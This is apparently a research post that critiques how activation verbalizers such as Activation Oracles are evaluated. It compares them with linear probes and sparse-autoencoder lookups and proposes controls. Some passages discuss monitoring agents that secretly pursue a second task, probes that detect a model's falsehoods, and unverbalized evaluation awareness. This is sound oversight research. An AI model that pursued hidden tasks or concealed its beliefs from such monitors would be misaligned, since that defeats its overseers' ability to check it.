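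The score of 0.94 doesn't quite establish Li and colleagues' conclusion that the verbalizer relies on its own world knowledge. Before fine-tuning, the target had also learned that a Mohammad Aziz is likely to be Pakistani, and its activations may well represent that association. LIT could have been reading the target's old stereotype instead of supplying its own. The experiment does establish that LIT failed to report the new facts, which were the only ones that could have distinguished the two models. Even this assumes that the target had learned the new facts, and Li and colleagues give recall figures for the fantasy facts but not for the shuffled ones.

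### What the zeros on the fantasy version mean

The fantasy target had learned its facts. Given openings such as "Gravos Brixuna is from", it supplied the right attribute with an accuracy ranging from 0.50 for board games to 0.92 for music genres, whereas an untrained Llama scored zero throughout. The verbalizers' zero scores therefore can't be due to the target lacking those facts.

A verbalizer that doesn't rely on its own knowledge could still score zero for two reasons. The target model may retrieve a person's favourite sport only when the text asks about sport, so the activations for "My name is Gravos Brixuna" wouldn't contain it. Or the activations may contain the sport, but the verbalizer can't turn it into a word it has never seen, such as "Zephyrball".

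A positive control would help, in which the answer is certainly available and the verbalizer ought to find it. For PersonaQA-Fantasy, the target could read a biography that mentions Zephyrball, and the verbalizer could then be asked the usual question about the favourite sport. If it still scored zero, the zeros in the table would be weak evidence about whose knowledge the verbalizer uses.

The control has to use the same wording as the test. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) tested an Activation Oracle on activations from text in which the target had already written its answer, which the oracle should have found easily. When asked "What answer is this model going to give?", the oracle was right in 2 of 16 cases. When asked "What is the model recommending?" about the same activations, it was right in 7. Both results fell short of the pass mark of roughly 10, but the oracle passed the control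 when given a closed question that listed the possible answers. An experimenter who had tried only the first wording could have concluded that the activations lacked the information, when the problem was the wording of the question.

### Teaching the facts to the verbalizer

Li and colleagues next asked whether the verbalizer would succeed if it knew the fantasy world too. They made a larger version with 200 invented people and at most ten possible values for each attribute. They trained the target on all 200 people and the verbalizer on 160, then tested on the other 40. They also trained a linear probe (a logistic classifier for each attribute) on one activation per person from the same 160.

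They then replaced the target with an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on the fantasy world, while the verbalizer kept its extra training. Any information about the personas now had to come from the verbalizer.

| Attribute | Both trained: Patchscopes | Both trained: LIT | Both trained: probe | Only verbalizer trained: Patchscopes | Only verbalizer trained: LIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
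| Country | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Food | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Drink | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Music | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Sport | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Game | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Mean | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The last row gives the simple average of the six scores. Neither verbalizer was less accurate with the untrained target, which knows nothing about the personas, than with the trained one. The small increases are within sampling error. With 40 people, a score of 0.25 on one attribute has a standard error of about 0.07, and the mean of six such scores has a standard error of about 0.03 if the attributes are independent. Accuracy still doesn't fall if we exclude the top row because even the trained target recalled only 20% of the countries. LIT then averages 0.25 with the trained target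 and 0.30 with the untrained one.

The two halves of the table may cover different people. When both models were trained, Li and colleagues tested all methods on people outside the verbalizer's training set. For the untrained target, they describe names that are in the verbalizer's knowledge, which suggests people from its training set, but they don't clearly say which people they used.

If the second experiment used the same 40 people as the first, neither model knew anything about them, and LIT scored 0.27 by guessing among the values it learned in training. The score of 0.24 with a trained target would then be no evidence that LIT read the attributes from the activation. If the second experiment instead used people from the verbalizer's training set, LIT could have recovered the name from the activation and recalled the attributes. The two experiments would then differ in the people as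 well as in the target, and the similar scores could be a coincidence. The second experiment would still show that a verbalizer can score 0.27 on facts the target doesn't have.

Li and colleagues write that a faithful verbalizer should score 0 with the untrained target. This holds for a verbalizer that declines to answer when the activation contains nothing relevant. One that always answers will sometimes guess correctly, about 10% of the time if there are ten equally common values and more often if some values are more common. Patchscopes makes many attempts, so it will be right even more often. The fair baseline is therefore the guessing rate, which a table of how often each value occurs would have provided.

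The probe column has the same gap. Li and colleagues think the probe's information more likely comes from the activations than from the probe itself. But a probe trained on 160 labelled people also learns which values are common, which may account for part of its mean of 0.25. That mean is also a poor estimate of the most anyone could extract, because the target model, when asked directly, recalled between 78% and 97% of the values for every attribute except country.

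### Changing one model at a time

A cleaner design uses two models, one that has learned the facts and one that hasn't, and tests all four combinations of target and verbalizer. Li and colleagues come close to this in a further Patchscopes experiment on the shuffled attributes. The target reads a person's name, and its activation fills the last place in a list of names and descriptions that the verbalizer continues. With an ordinary Llama as the verbalizer, accuracy was 0.01 to 0.03 across the first ten layers, whether or not the target had learned the shuffled facts. When both models had learned them, accuracy was 0.19 to 0.35.

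The informative combination, an ordinary target with a verbalizer that knows the facts, is missing. If it also reached 0.19 to 0.35, the verbalizer would need only the name, but if it stayed near 0.02, the target's knowledge would matter. The appendix text describes this pairing, but the table and its caption give the reverse.

Another of their experiments produced a small success. The target was given a list of someone's shuffled attributes followed by "Their name is", and the verbalizer had to name the person. The verbalizer had learned only the original attributes, so it couldn't have worked out the name itself. When the target had learned the shuffled facts, the verbalizer gave part of the correct name in up to 14% of cases, though rates that high came only from the last few layers. It never did so when the target hadn't learned them, so this information came from the target.

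However, the target was about to write the first name by its last layers. A verbalizer with nearly the same weights only had to finish the computation, so this was not a deep reading of the target. The verbalizer never produced a full name. Li and colleagues suggest using the logit lens instead, a much simpler method that converts an intermediate activation directly into a prediction of the next token.

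### The replication with Activation Oracles

The verbalizers in these experiments had either no training or training on LatentQA alone. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with Activation Oracles. Because the original data were not public, they made their own version of PersonaQA-Shuffled with 100 people and 500 texts about each. They left out the fantasy version because they wanted words the models had already seen. Each oracle was trained on activations from the original model and then, without further training, read activations from a copy fine-tuned on the personas.

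For the three open models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B), accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained verbalizer to about 14% for an oracle trained on the full mixture. For Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35%, and the training mixture made no clear difference. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have absorbed the facts differently, or that its higher score may be due to differences in how they trained its oracle.

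These numbers have no probe baseline because many attribute values belonged to only three to five of the 100 people, too few to train a classifier. Karvonen and colleagues instead cite the 25% probe accuracy from Li and colleagues' larger fantasy dataset. That figure comes from different facts, a different model and a choice of at most ten values, so the gap between it and the oracle's 14% doesn't measure how much the oracle missed.

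The target models' knowledge was also brittle. They correctly answered more than 80% of open-ended questions, such as what Maria Silva's favourite sport is, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is hockey, where chance is 50%. Karvonen and colleagues take this as a sign that the activations may not represent the facts robustly, which would partly explain the low scores.

But on the same yes/no questions, the oracles for Llama and Qwen did better than the target models, which is hard to explain if the activations lacked the facts. This is also the replication's best evidence that the oracles were getting information from the activations, because yes and no were correct equally often, so guessing would score 50%.

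Nobody has measured the guessing rate for the open-ended questions. Always giving the same answer would score 3% to 5% if three to five people share that value, and more for a common value such as football. The untrained verbalizer's 5% is not a good substitute, because training teaches an oracle to give short, typical answers, which may improve its guesses as well as its reading of activations. Running the same oracle on activations from the original model, which has no information about these people, would show how much of the 14% comes from guessing.

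The replication therefore partly counters Li and colleagues' finding that verbalizers fail when only the target has the facts. Haiku's score of 35% and the yes/no results support Karvonen and colleagues' claim that oracles can recover facts that fine-tuning put into a model. For the open models, the evidence from open-ended questions is weak. On Li and colleagues' shuffled data, LIT averages about 0.04 over the six attributes, and Patchscopes, which makes many attempts, averages 0.12. The datasets and scoring differ, but the replication's 14% is not far above Patchscopes' score, and repeated guessing without activations reached 0.08. The replication also doesn't address the fantasy result, because an oracle that can pick "cricket" for the right person may still be unable to produce a word it hasn't learned.

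### Censored topics in Chinese models

PersonaQA uses fine-tuning to create a difference in knowledge between the target and the verbalizer. In an actual audit, the two usually know the same things, so it is hard to tell whether a correct answer came from the target's activations or from the verbalizer's own knowledge. In the test on Qwen3 models that evade censored topics, a text-only copy did as well as the oracle, and *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* concludes that the oracle's own knowledge dominated.

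The three topics were the persecution of Falun Gong, the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 and the detention camps for Uyghurs. The oracle always distinguished them from harmless topics, which Jakkli and colleagues call a low bar. But the oracle had learned about these events from the same training data as its target model. If someone asks whether the model is hiding information about organ harvesting, the oracle can answer from the question alone.

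Jakkli and colleagues therefore ran the oracle without activations, and it revealed the censored information more readily than before. On Falun Gong and Tiananmen, it sometimes gave better answers than the oracle that received real activations. They think the oracle's training, which included many questions about system prompts and hidden information, had partly undone the censorship that Qwen3 learned. An oracle may reveal facts that its target withholds simply because it is a less restricted copy of the same model.

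The oracle may still have used the activations when it had them. They could have encoded the target's tendency to withhold information along with the topic, which would explain why the oracle revealed less with them. But after this comparison, an auditor has no reason to cite the oracle's answers as evidence of what the target was concealing. Testing whether the answers come from the activations would require a fact that Qwen3's oracle can't supply on its own, or a target that lacks a fact the oracle can supply.

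### Running the controls

Four controls cover most of the possibilities between these cases. Each changes only the activation and keeps the same question, scoring rule and number of attempts as the main test. The controls differ in what information the verbalizer can still use.

| Activation given to the verbalizer | What can still produce a correct answer |
|---|---|
| None | The question and the verbalizer's own knowledge |
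| A random vector | The same, with the prompt in its usual format |
| An activation from another input to the same target | The same, plus anything common to all of the target's activations |
| An activation from the same input to a target without the knowledge | The question, the verbalizer's own knowledge and the input text |

The control without activations is the easiest to run, and *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends it as a standard check. But a trained verbalizer has always had activations in its prompt and may behave oddly without them. If it refuses or rambles, its low score underestimates what it could have guessed. Injecting a random vector keeps the prompt closer to the training format. For an Activation Oracle, only the vector's direction matters, because the injection formula sets the length. Most random directions don't resemble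 real activations, though, so this control can also produce nonsense.

Activations from other inputs avoid that problem because they are realistic. In PersonaQA, the experimenter can randomly swap activations among the test people and score each answer against the person whom the activation was supposed to represent. Guessing common values still works as well as usual, so the score directly estimates the guessing rate. If the question refers to "this person", a verbalizer that reads activations will describe the person whose activation it received. If the question names Maria Silva, the name and the activation point to different people, and the answers show which one the verbalizer follows.

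When fine-tuning has spread information across all of a model's activations, the control should change the model rather than the input. In the secret-word models of Torrielli and colleagues, for example, activations from another prompt would also carry the secret, so the comparison should use a model with a different secret.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows why such a comparison is needed. It used a set of fine-tuned models, each associated with one word, and counted how often the descriptions of each model mentioned each word in the set. Most words rarely appeared for the wrong model, but for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models associated with other words. A high hit rate for the "book" model alone would have looked like successful reading, although much of it came from the verbalizer's tendency to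 use a common word.

Changing the target model while keeping the input the same is the most informative of the four controls, because it holds both the text and the question constant. A model fine-tuned in the same way on different facts is a better comparison than the original model, since any fine-tuning changes the activations somewhat and may affect the verbalizer's answers for reasons unrelated to the facts. With either comparison, the experiment also needs proof that the target with the knowledge can recall it, and a positive control for the verbalizer.

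When both models already have information about the subject, a single accuracy score can't show which model's information the verbalizer's answer reflects. Li and colleagues propose collecting questions that the target and the verbalizer answer differently when given the same input, and checking whether the target's activations change the verbalizer's answer. Facts from after one model's training cut-off would provide such questions without fine-tuning. Evaluators should then score each answer twice, against what the target learned and against what the verbalizer learned, as in the shuffled PersonaQA test, where LIT matched 3% of one set of countries and 94% of the other.

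## Training a linear probe on the same activations

A linear probe tests whether it took a language model to extract a verbalizer's answer from the activations, while removing the activations or changing the target model tests where the answer came from. The probe has one weight for each number in the activation, so it has no general knowledge and can't make up a plausible reply. If it does as well as the verbalizer, a weighted sum of those numbers was enough to extract the answer.

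### The recipe

Suppose an experimenter wants to detect harmful requests to the target model and has a few hundred requests labelled safe or unsafe. Tsatsos (2026) trained probes of this kind on four base models in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, and the experimenter can follow the same procedure.

The experimenter first runs the target model on every request and saves the activations that the verbalizer would receive, from the same layer and token positions. A basic probe takes one vector per request, so several positions have to become one. Tsatsos averaged the last 8 tokens. The next step is to standardize each number in the vector by subtracting its mean over the training examples and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise a few numbers could dominate just because they are large. The probe is then a logistic regression:

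$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability that the request is unsafe. With $y_i = 1$ for unsafe requests and 0 for safe ones, fitting finds the $w$ and $b$ that minimize

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 - C \sum_i \left[\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - p_i) \,\right]$$

The sum grows when the probe is confidently wrong, and the first term keeps the weights small. A smaller $C$ shrinks the weights more. Tsatsos used $C = 1$, the default in the software library scikit-learn.

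With 450 requests and 4,096 weights, a probe could fit its training examples almost perfectly even if the labels were random. It should therefore be judged only by its score on new examples, which must differ from the training examples in more than wording. Tsatsos used XSTest, which contains harmless requests with alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", and unsafe counterparts, such as "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos grouped each type of safe prompt with its unsafe counterpart, which gave eight groups, then trained on seven and tested on the remaining one, repeating this until each group had been tested. A random split would have put near-copies of the test prompts into the training data.

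Which group to hold out for testing depends on the question. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* trained probes to identify which of five secret concepts a fine-tuned model was hiding. The probes used activations pooled from 20 such models, four for each concept, and predicted the concept well even from off-topic prompts. But unless the test set contains whole models left out of the probes' training data, the probes may have learned to recognise the individual models instead of their concepts.

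The experimenter also has to choose the layer without looking at the test group. Picking the layer with the best test score would inflate the probe's result, because the best of several dozen noisy scores is partly luck. For each layer, Tsatsos fitted a simple classifier on six of the seven training groups, scored it on the seventh, rotated through all seven and chose the layer with the best average score. On Llama-3.1-8B, the choice ranged from layer 12 to layer 23, depending on which group was held out for testing. If the verbalizer receives activations from one fixed layer, the main comparison should use a probe at that layer. A probe at a freely chosen layer instead measures what the best simple tool could have achieved.

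The last step is to compute the AUC on the held-out groups from the probe's score $w \cdot h + b$. A fair comparison requires a graded score from the verbalizer too. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) obtained one by asking an Activation Oracle whether the target model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment, then taking the difference between the oracle's raw scores for the two words. The paper used both orders of the options because models tend to favour whichever comes last.

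### Probes for several activations

A verbalizer that receives 50 activations has an advantage over a probe that receives one. The simplest fix is a mean-pooled probe, which averages the vectors over all $S$ positions and applies the same logistic regression to the average. This works well if the property affects most positions, but averaging dilutes evidence that appears at only one token.

An attention probe learns which positions to weight. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, used a version with two learned vectors, $q$ and $v$:

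$$\text{score} = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \alpha_s \,(v \cdot h_s), \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_s}}{\sum_{t} e^{q \cdot h_t}}$$

The weights $\alpha_s$ add up to 1. If $q$ is zero, they are all equal and the probe is mean-pooled. With any other $q$, the weights depend on the activations, so the probe as a whole is no longer linear.

Larger probes can also combine layers. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared averages of single-layer linear probes with an "axial" probe, a small transformer that attends first across tokens and then across layers. A probe of that size is a fair baseline for testing whether a verbalizer detects more. But the success of any complex probe is weaker evidence than a linear probe's that the activation encodes the property.

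### Checking the probe with word counts

A probe can separate harmful requests from harmless ones just by detecting vocabulary, because the two usually contain different words and activations carry information about words. Training a linear classifier on the text itself tests for this. TF-IDF turns each text into a list of word counts, giving less weight to words that occur in most texts, and a logistic regression learns one weight per word.

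Tsatsos trained several text classifiers and compared the probes with the best one, which used short sequences of characters. On XSTest, the probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher. On 2,474 prompts from other sources, it was 0.03 to 0.20 higher, depending on the model, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign requests that sounded harmful. The probes had therefore learned, in part, to detect harmful-sounding wording. Tsatsos also cites a result less favourable to probes, in which Wang and colleagues found that word-count classifiers matched them at detecting malicious requests.

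A tie between a verbalizer and a linear probe is hard to interpret without a word-count baseline. If the baseline scores just as well, the verbalizer and probe may have recovered only the vocabulary of the input.

### The hard chain-of-thought tasks

The main evidence on how oracles compare with probes comes from nine tasks designed for a different purpose. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues released them in March 2026 in *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*. The tasks are about the written reasoning of language models, and most use reasoning by Qwen3-32B. The researchers wanted problems on which reading the reasoning alone falls short, so that better methods could show an improvement.

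Ivanova and colleagues put much of their work into the labels. One task is to predict whether the model will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. A single continuation would be a poor label because the model samples its words at random and might stop in one run but not the next. For the test set, they generated 50 continuations from each point. They labelled a point "yes" if the model stopped after 20 to 60 tokens in at least 45 of them, "no" if it was still reasoning after 200 tokens in at least 45, and discarded the other points. They also balanced the two classes by length, because long reasoning is more likely to be near its end.

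Two other tasks require the methods to detect whether an opinion or hint in the prompt swayed the model's answer. In one, the model gives its opinion on a moral dilemma after the user has stated a view. In the other, it answers a question after reading that a Stanford professor favours one option. The label comes from how often the model's answer changes when the researchers remove the opinion or hint. The professor's option is always correct, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the hint swayed the model.

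Ivanova and colleagues trained linear probes, attention probes, and probes on SAE features, as well as a TF-IDF classifier on the text of the reasoning. They compared these with GPT-5.2 as a text monitor, which received the reasoning and a task description, with or without a few labelled examples. For yes/no tasks, their main score is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. Coin-flipping gives 0.25 and always giving the same answer gives 0. These are the tasks for which the post states scores, with AUC or $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) where noted:

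| Task | Training data similar to the test data | Training data from another domain |
|---|---|---|
| Will the model stop reasoning soon? | Text monitors: AUC 0.60–0.62 | All probes: AUC above 0.90; text monitors: below chance |
| Did the user's opinion sway the model? | Linear probe 0.81; best text monitor 0.83 | Probes and text monitors near chance; TF-IDF drops least |
| Did the professor's hint sway the model? | Text monitors 0.77; linear probe 0.66; TF-IDF 0.65; SAE probe 0.63; attention probe 0.60 | Attention probe 0.67; zero-shot text monitor 0.46; TF-IDF 0.40 |
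| Will the model report high or low confidence afterwards? | No method above 0.48 | All methods fail; probes near 0 |
| Is this answer unusual for the model? | Best method 0.26 above chance; text monitors ahead of probes | Most methods near chance |
| How undecided is the model at this point? | $R^2$: attention probe 0.42; text monitor 0.25; TF-IDF 0.15; linear probe below 0 | All below 0 |

Linear and SAE probes scored best on a task about whether Gemma 3 27B will use a command to delete itself after repeated failure, but their AUCs were close to those of the text monitors. Text monitors did better than linear probes at judging whether a piece of reasoning was longer than the model's average. The ninth task, choosing which sentences to keep in a shortened version of the reasoning, doesn't suit a probe.

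The trained methods did slightly better overall, though Ivanova and colleagues point out that these methods also had far more training data. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, the later conference paper on the same testbed, reports that no method dominates out of distribution.

In the first row, which looks like the best case for using activations, TF-IDF also beat the text monitors, so some of the signal must be in the words. GPT-5.2 missed it because it kept predicting that the model was about to stop, for at least 93% of points in the out-of-domain setting. An oracle that matched the probes on this task would therefore not have shown that activations contain something the text lacks.

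The task about the user's opinion also has a shortcut. Swayed reasoning tends to come from questions where the model was undecided, and a classifier that used only the model's uncertainty reached an AUC of 0.83. Bauer and colleagues report the same AUC for the original Activation Oracle on a sycophancy test built from the same collection of dilemmas. The test sets may differ, but an oracle with that score may have detected only that the model was unsure.

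### Oracles trained on the same tasks

Bauer and colleagues expected to improve Activation Oracles by training them on narrow tasks, and used tasks from Ivanova and colleagues. They write in their appendix that narrow training could "quite consistently match the performance of linear probes" but never significantly exceeded it. They now advise anyone training an oracle to aim for a probe's performance.

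This is the most direct comparison, since both methods learned from the same kind of labels. But Bauer and colleagues give no scores, and several features of the tasks make a tie likely however good the oracle is. The test set for the stopping task has 58 examples. If these were evenly divided between the classes, an AUC of 0.90 would have a standard error of about 0.04, so an oracle could be several points better than a probe without the difference being statistically significant. On the tasks where every method is near chance, the activations may not contain the answer, so a tie there isn't evidence about the quality of either method.

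A linear probe is also not always the strongest probe. In estimating how undecided the model was, the attention probe explained 42% of the variance, while the linear probe did worse than always guessing the average. An oracle that only matched the linear probe on that task would be far behind a fairly small classifier. Since an oracle usually receives many activations, it should have to beat an attention probe as well.

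The finding is still somewhat informative, because an oracle can in principle compute anything a linear probe can and much more. If that extra capacity had been useful, training on thousands of labelled examples should have revealed a benefit somewhere. Most likely, an oracle trained on labels for a fixed question becomes another classifier, one that takes more compute than a probe. The experiment doesn't test whether an oracle without such training also matches a probe.

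### Probes and a Natural Language Autoencoder on one task

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, evaluated both linear probes and an NLA on identifying which of nine kinds of text had produced an activation. The nine kinds included harmful requests, mathematics problems and toxic comments. The paper's main aim was to reuse tools across models. Kim, Mun and Han trained adapters that translate activations from several language models into a shared space and back, so that a probe or verbalizer made for one model can process activations from another.

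A linear classifier trained in the shared space on data from four models was 94.4% to 97.4% accurate on those models and 95.4% accurate on OLMo-2-7B, which had supplied no training data. For the NLA, Qwen2.5-7B's verbalizer described each activation in words, and a TF-IDF classifier sorted the descriptions. This method was 95.3% accurate on Qwen's own activations, 88.2% to 94.4% accurate on translated activations from the same four models, and 84.9% accurate on OLMo's. Its highest accuracy on the four models' translated activations therefore only matched the linear classifier's lowest accuracy on those models.

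The comparison isn't quite even, because the probe learned from 3,600 activations and the description classifier from 540 descriptions of Qwen activations. Most of the NLA's deficit on OLMo also comes from sentiment texts, of which the classifier recognised 6%, compared with an average of about 95% for the other eight categories. A probe could still decode sentiment from OLMo's activations in the shared space, so the information was lost either in the translation back to Qwen's format or in the wording of the descriptions. Without the probe, someone might have concluded that OLMo's activations didn't encode sentiment.

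Kim and colleagues also ran the TF-IDF classifier on the original texts, where it scored 79.6%. They explain that the NLA's descriptions use a more consistent vocabulary than the texts, which makes them easier to sort by word counts. The NLA's 95.3% is therefore not a sign of privileged information. A language model that read the originals would be a stronger baseline. The nine kinds of text also came from different datasets, so a method could often identify them by format.

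### Labels and questions fixed in advance

Defenders of verbalizers can accept all of this and reply that a probe solves an easier problem, because it needs labels and a property chosen in advance, whereas a verbalizer can take a new question without new labels or training. *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails*, a five-task version of the same testbed, similarly distinguishes "artisanal" methods, which need task-specific data, from off-the-shelf ones.

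Probes may need fewer labels than this suggests. Tyagi and Heimersheim studied the case an auditor is likely to face, with plenty of examples of normal behaviour and very few of the behaviour of interest. They trained probes to detect spam emails and dishonest answers from between 1 and 10 positive examples. Using many negative examples instead of an equal number raised the AUC by an average of 0.045 for spam (1,750 negatives) and 0.055 for dishonesty (340 negatives). With 50 to 150 positives, the extra negatives made almost no difference. Having GPT-4o-mini write additional positive examples helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but generating 10 or 20 times as many made the probes worse.

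The word "reliable" in the paper's title is too strong for this evidence. The average gains cover the five probe types with the highest AUC, and an auditor with three positive examples can't know which types those will be. The spam experiment also kept only emails that the target model classified correctly when prompted, so prompting would have solved the task perfectly. The result may not extend to properties that prompting doesn't reveal. Tyagi and Heimersheim call spam a relatively simple concept.

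A shortage of labels is a weaker reason to leave out the probe than it used to be. Karvonen and colleagues trained no probes on PersonaQA for this reason. A probe would have been worth trying, because each attribute value had three to five people, which is within the range that Tyagi and Heimersheim tested, and more than 90 others were available as negatives.

A verbalizer also needs labeled examples before anyone relies on it. Its answers can change with the wording of the question, and without examples whose answers are known, nobody can tell which wording works or how often the answers are wrong. An auditor who has collected 50 such examples to validate a verbalizer can also use them to cross-validate a probe. The verbalizer therefore saves labeling only on questions whose answers the auditor doesn't check, where a confident error is also hardest to notice.

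The question does not always have to be fixed before the probe is trained. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a model has just stated something it believes to be false. To monitor an agent, they add a question to the transcript after each action, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and fill in the model's answer as "Yes" or "No". The difference between the probe's scores for the two answers indicates which one the model believes to be false. The same probe can therefore handle any yes/no question without retraining, provided that the model has a belief about the answer.

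Training the probe required a dataset of 163,016 labelled transcripts. But Hollinsworth and colleagues built most of it from existing datasets, and they chose falsehoods that contradict something stated earlier in the transcript, so the labels hold for any model that processes the text. Training an Activation Oracle takes around a million examples, though nobody counts those as a labelling requirement.

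Neither trick lets a probe answer an open-ended question, such as why a model abandoned an approach, so probes can't serve as a baseline for the verbalizer on those questions.

### Data unlike the training data

Linear probes can learn quirks of their training set and fail on other data. A further argument for verbalizers is that a language model's broad training should help it avoid this, but such training evidently did not protect GPT-5.2 in the tasks of Ivanova and colleagues. Linear probes could tell whether a user's opinion had swayed the model on moral dilemmas, but fell to about chance when the model was judging whether comments were sarcastic. GPT-5.2 fell just as far on that task, and on the professor's hint it dropped from 0.77 to 0.46 while the attention probe held up.

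Part of the out-of-domain drop in performance comes from the threshold rather than the probe's ranking of examples. When predicting the confidence the model would state, the attention probe scored near zero out of domain although its AUC was 0.6. It ranked examples slightly better than chance, but the cut-off chosen on ethical dilemmas was wrong for mathematics puzzles. A handful of labelled examples from the new domain could correct the cut-off, though this would not help a probe whose ranking is at chance.

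Broader training data also helps. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained falsehood probes mainly on artificial conversations with added follow-up questions, then tested them on agents secretly pursuing a second task in simulated workplaces. The strongest probes reached an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor given the agent's actions but not its reasoning. Accuracy on this test improved with the size of the training set. These were the larger kinds of probe, so the result is about practical detection and doesn't show that a linear classifier would have been enough.

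Tsatsos applied probes trained on base models to the chat and reasoning models derived from them. Further training had rotated the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts by 17° to 35°, but the AUC changed by at most 0.027 on XSTest and 0.053 on prompts from other sources. An auditor can therefore keep using a probe after at least some updates to the target model, so the same labels can be used for several models.

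There is less evidence on verbalizers. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on classification datasets left out of training, but a fair comparison needs probes that were also trained on other datasets and then applied to the held-out ones. Training an oracle to match a probe can also make it less general. When Bauer and colleagues trained an oracle on groups of tasks one after another, it lost its ability to do tasks outside the current group. They recommend that at least 10% of the data at every stage come from other tasks. Experimenters who report that a narrowly trained oracle matches a probe should show that the same oracle can still answer other questions.

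### What a tie means

If a verbalizer and a linear probe perform equally well, that strengthens the claim that the information is in the activation. The word-count check is still needed to show that the information goes beyond vocabulary.

Equal scores for the probe and the verbalizer are little evidence that the verbalizer reveals what the target model knows, because the verbalizer may have reconstructed the request and judged it with its own knowledge. Comparing individual answers is more informative than comparing total scores. If the probe and the verbalizer are both right on examples where a text-only model fails, they are more likely to be using the same information in the activations.

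A verbalizer that only matches a linear probe may still be worth using, depending on whether it was trained on the task. If it learned the task from the same labels as the probe, it isn't worth using for that task, because it has lost its main advantage and takes far more compute to run. It needs a full language model, while the probe needs one dot product per activation. If it never trained on the task and still matches a well-trained probe, it saves someone the work of collecting a training set, which would be a good reason to use it.

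## Looking up sparse-autoencoder features

Unlike a linear probe, SAE feature lookup doesn't need a question chosen in advance. This makes it the older white-box tool closest to a verbalizer for answering open-ended questions.

### From an activation to an answer

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) summarizes the superposition hypothesis, which motivates SAEs. Under this hypothesis, a language model represents more concepts than an activation has numbers, so the concepts overlap and no single number stands for one concept. The SAE's dictionary is meant to separate them.

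The first step of a lookup is to encode the activation $h$. For each feature $i$, the SAE computes a strength $f_i$, and from these strengths it can rebuild $h$:

$$f_i = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot h + b_i), \qquad \hat{h} = c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature's direction and $c$ is a constant vector. Training adjusts $w_i$, $b_i$, $d_i$ and $c$ to make $\hat{h}$ close to $h$ while penalizing many active features, so most strengths are zero.

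The auditor then sorts the features by strength and keeps the top few. A feature is a direction with no name, so researchers collect the texts that activate it most, and a language model usually writes a short label from them. The auditor reads the stored labels or the texts themselves, and a person or an AI agent uses them to answer the question.

The following example is invented. Suppose that activations had only three numbers, that the vector at "States" in "released in the United States" was (3, 1, 2), and that the SAE had five features:

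| Label | $w_i$ | $b_i$ | Strength $f_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | (0.5, 0, 1) | −0.5 | 3.0 |
| Countries | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 2.0 |
| Film and album releases | (0, −1, 1) | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Prices and money | (0, 1, 0) | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cooking | (−1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |

If the lookup shows three features and the question is which currency the country uses, any reader will answer "the dollar", using their own knowledge to get from the country in the list to its currency. A fourth feature, "Prices and money", wouldn't name the dollar either. A lookup therefore leaves room for the reader's own knowledge, as a verbalizer does, but anyone can check the list to see what the activation contributed.

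### What makes the baseline strong or weak

A feature lookup can only find concepts for which the SAE has a feature. The SAE learns its features from the activations in its training data, so it will probably lack one for a concept that is rare or missing there. A small dictionary has too few features to cover rare concepts, but a very large one may split a concept into many narrow features, none of which ranks high.

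Feature labels can also be unreliable. A label written from the examples that activate a feature most strongly may not describe what the feature responds to at lower strengths. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that many features are uninformative on their own and groups them into hypotheses about how a model changed during training. In its user studies, people found the hypotheses interesting and valid, but only some of the hypotheses helped with a practical task.

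Plausible labels also don't prove that the SAE learned anything. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that random baselines were competitive with a fully trained SAE on four common measures of quality. An experimenter could use such a baseline as a control by labelling its features in the same way and giving them to the same reader. If the reader answers as well from the random features, training the SAE did not improve the answers.

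Ranking features by strength can fill the list with features that are active on almost any text. When a second model is available for comparison, auditors can instead rank features by how much their strength differs between the two models. OpenAI uses this ranking to look for features that cause an unexpected behaviour that appeared after fine-tuning, but warns that the features that differ most may not cause it. It therefore also changes the model's activations along each selected feature and checks whether the behaviour changes.

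Returning more labels makes it more likely that the important one is included, but harder to find it. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) let an agent choose up to 32 token positions per call and returned the 15 strongest features at each, with labels from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores SAE features. With five calls, the agent could receive up to 2,400 labels for one question.

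### The hidden objective

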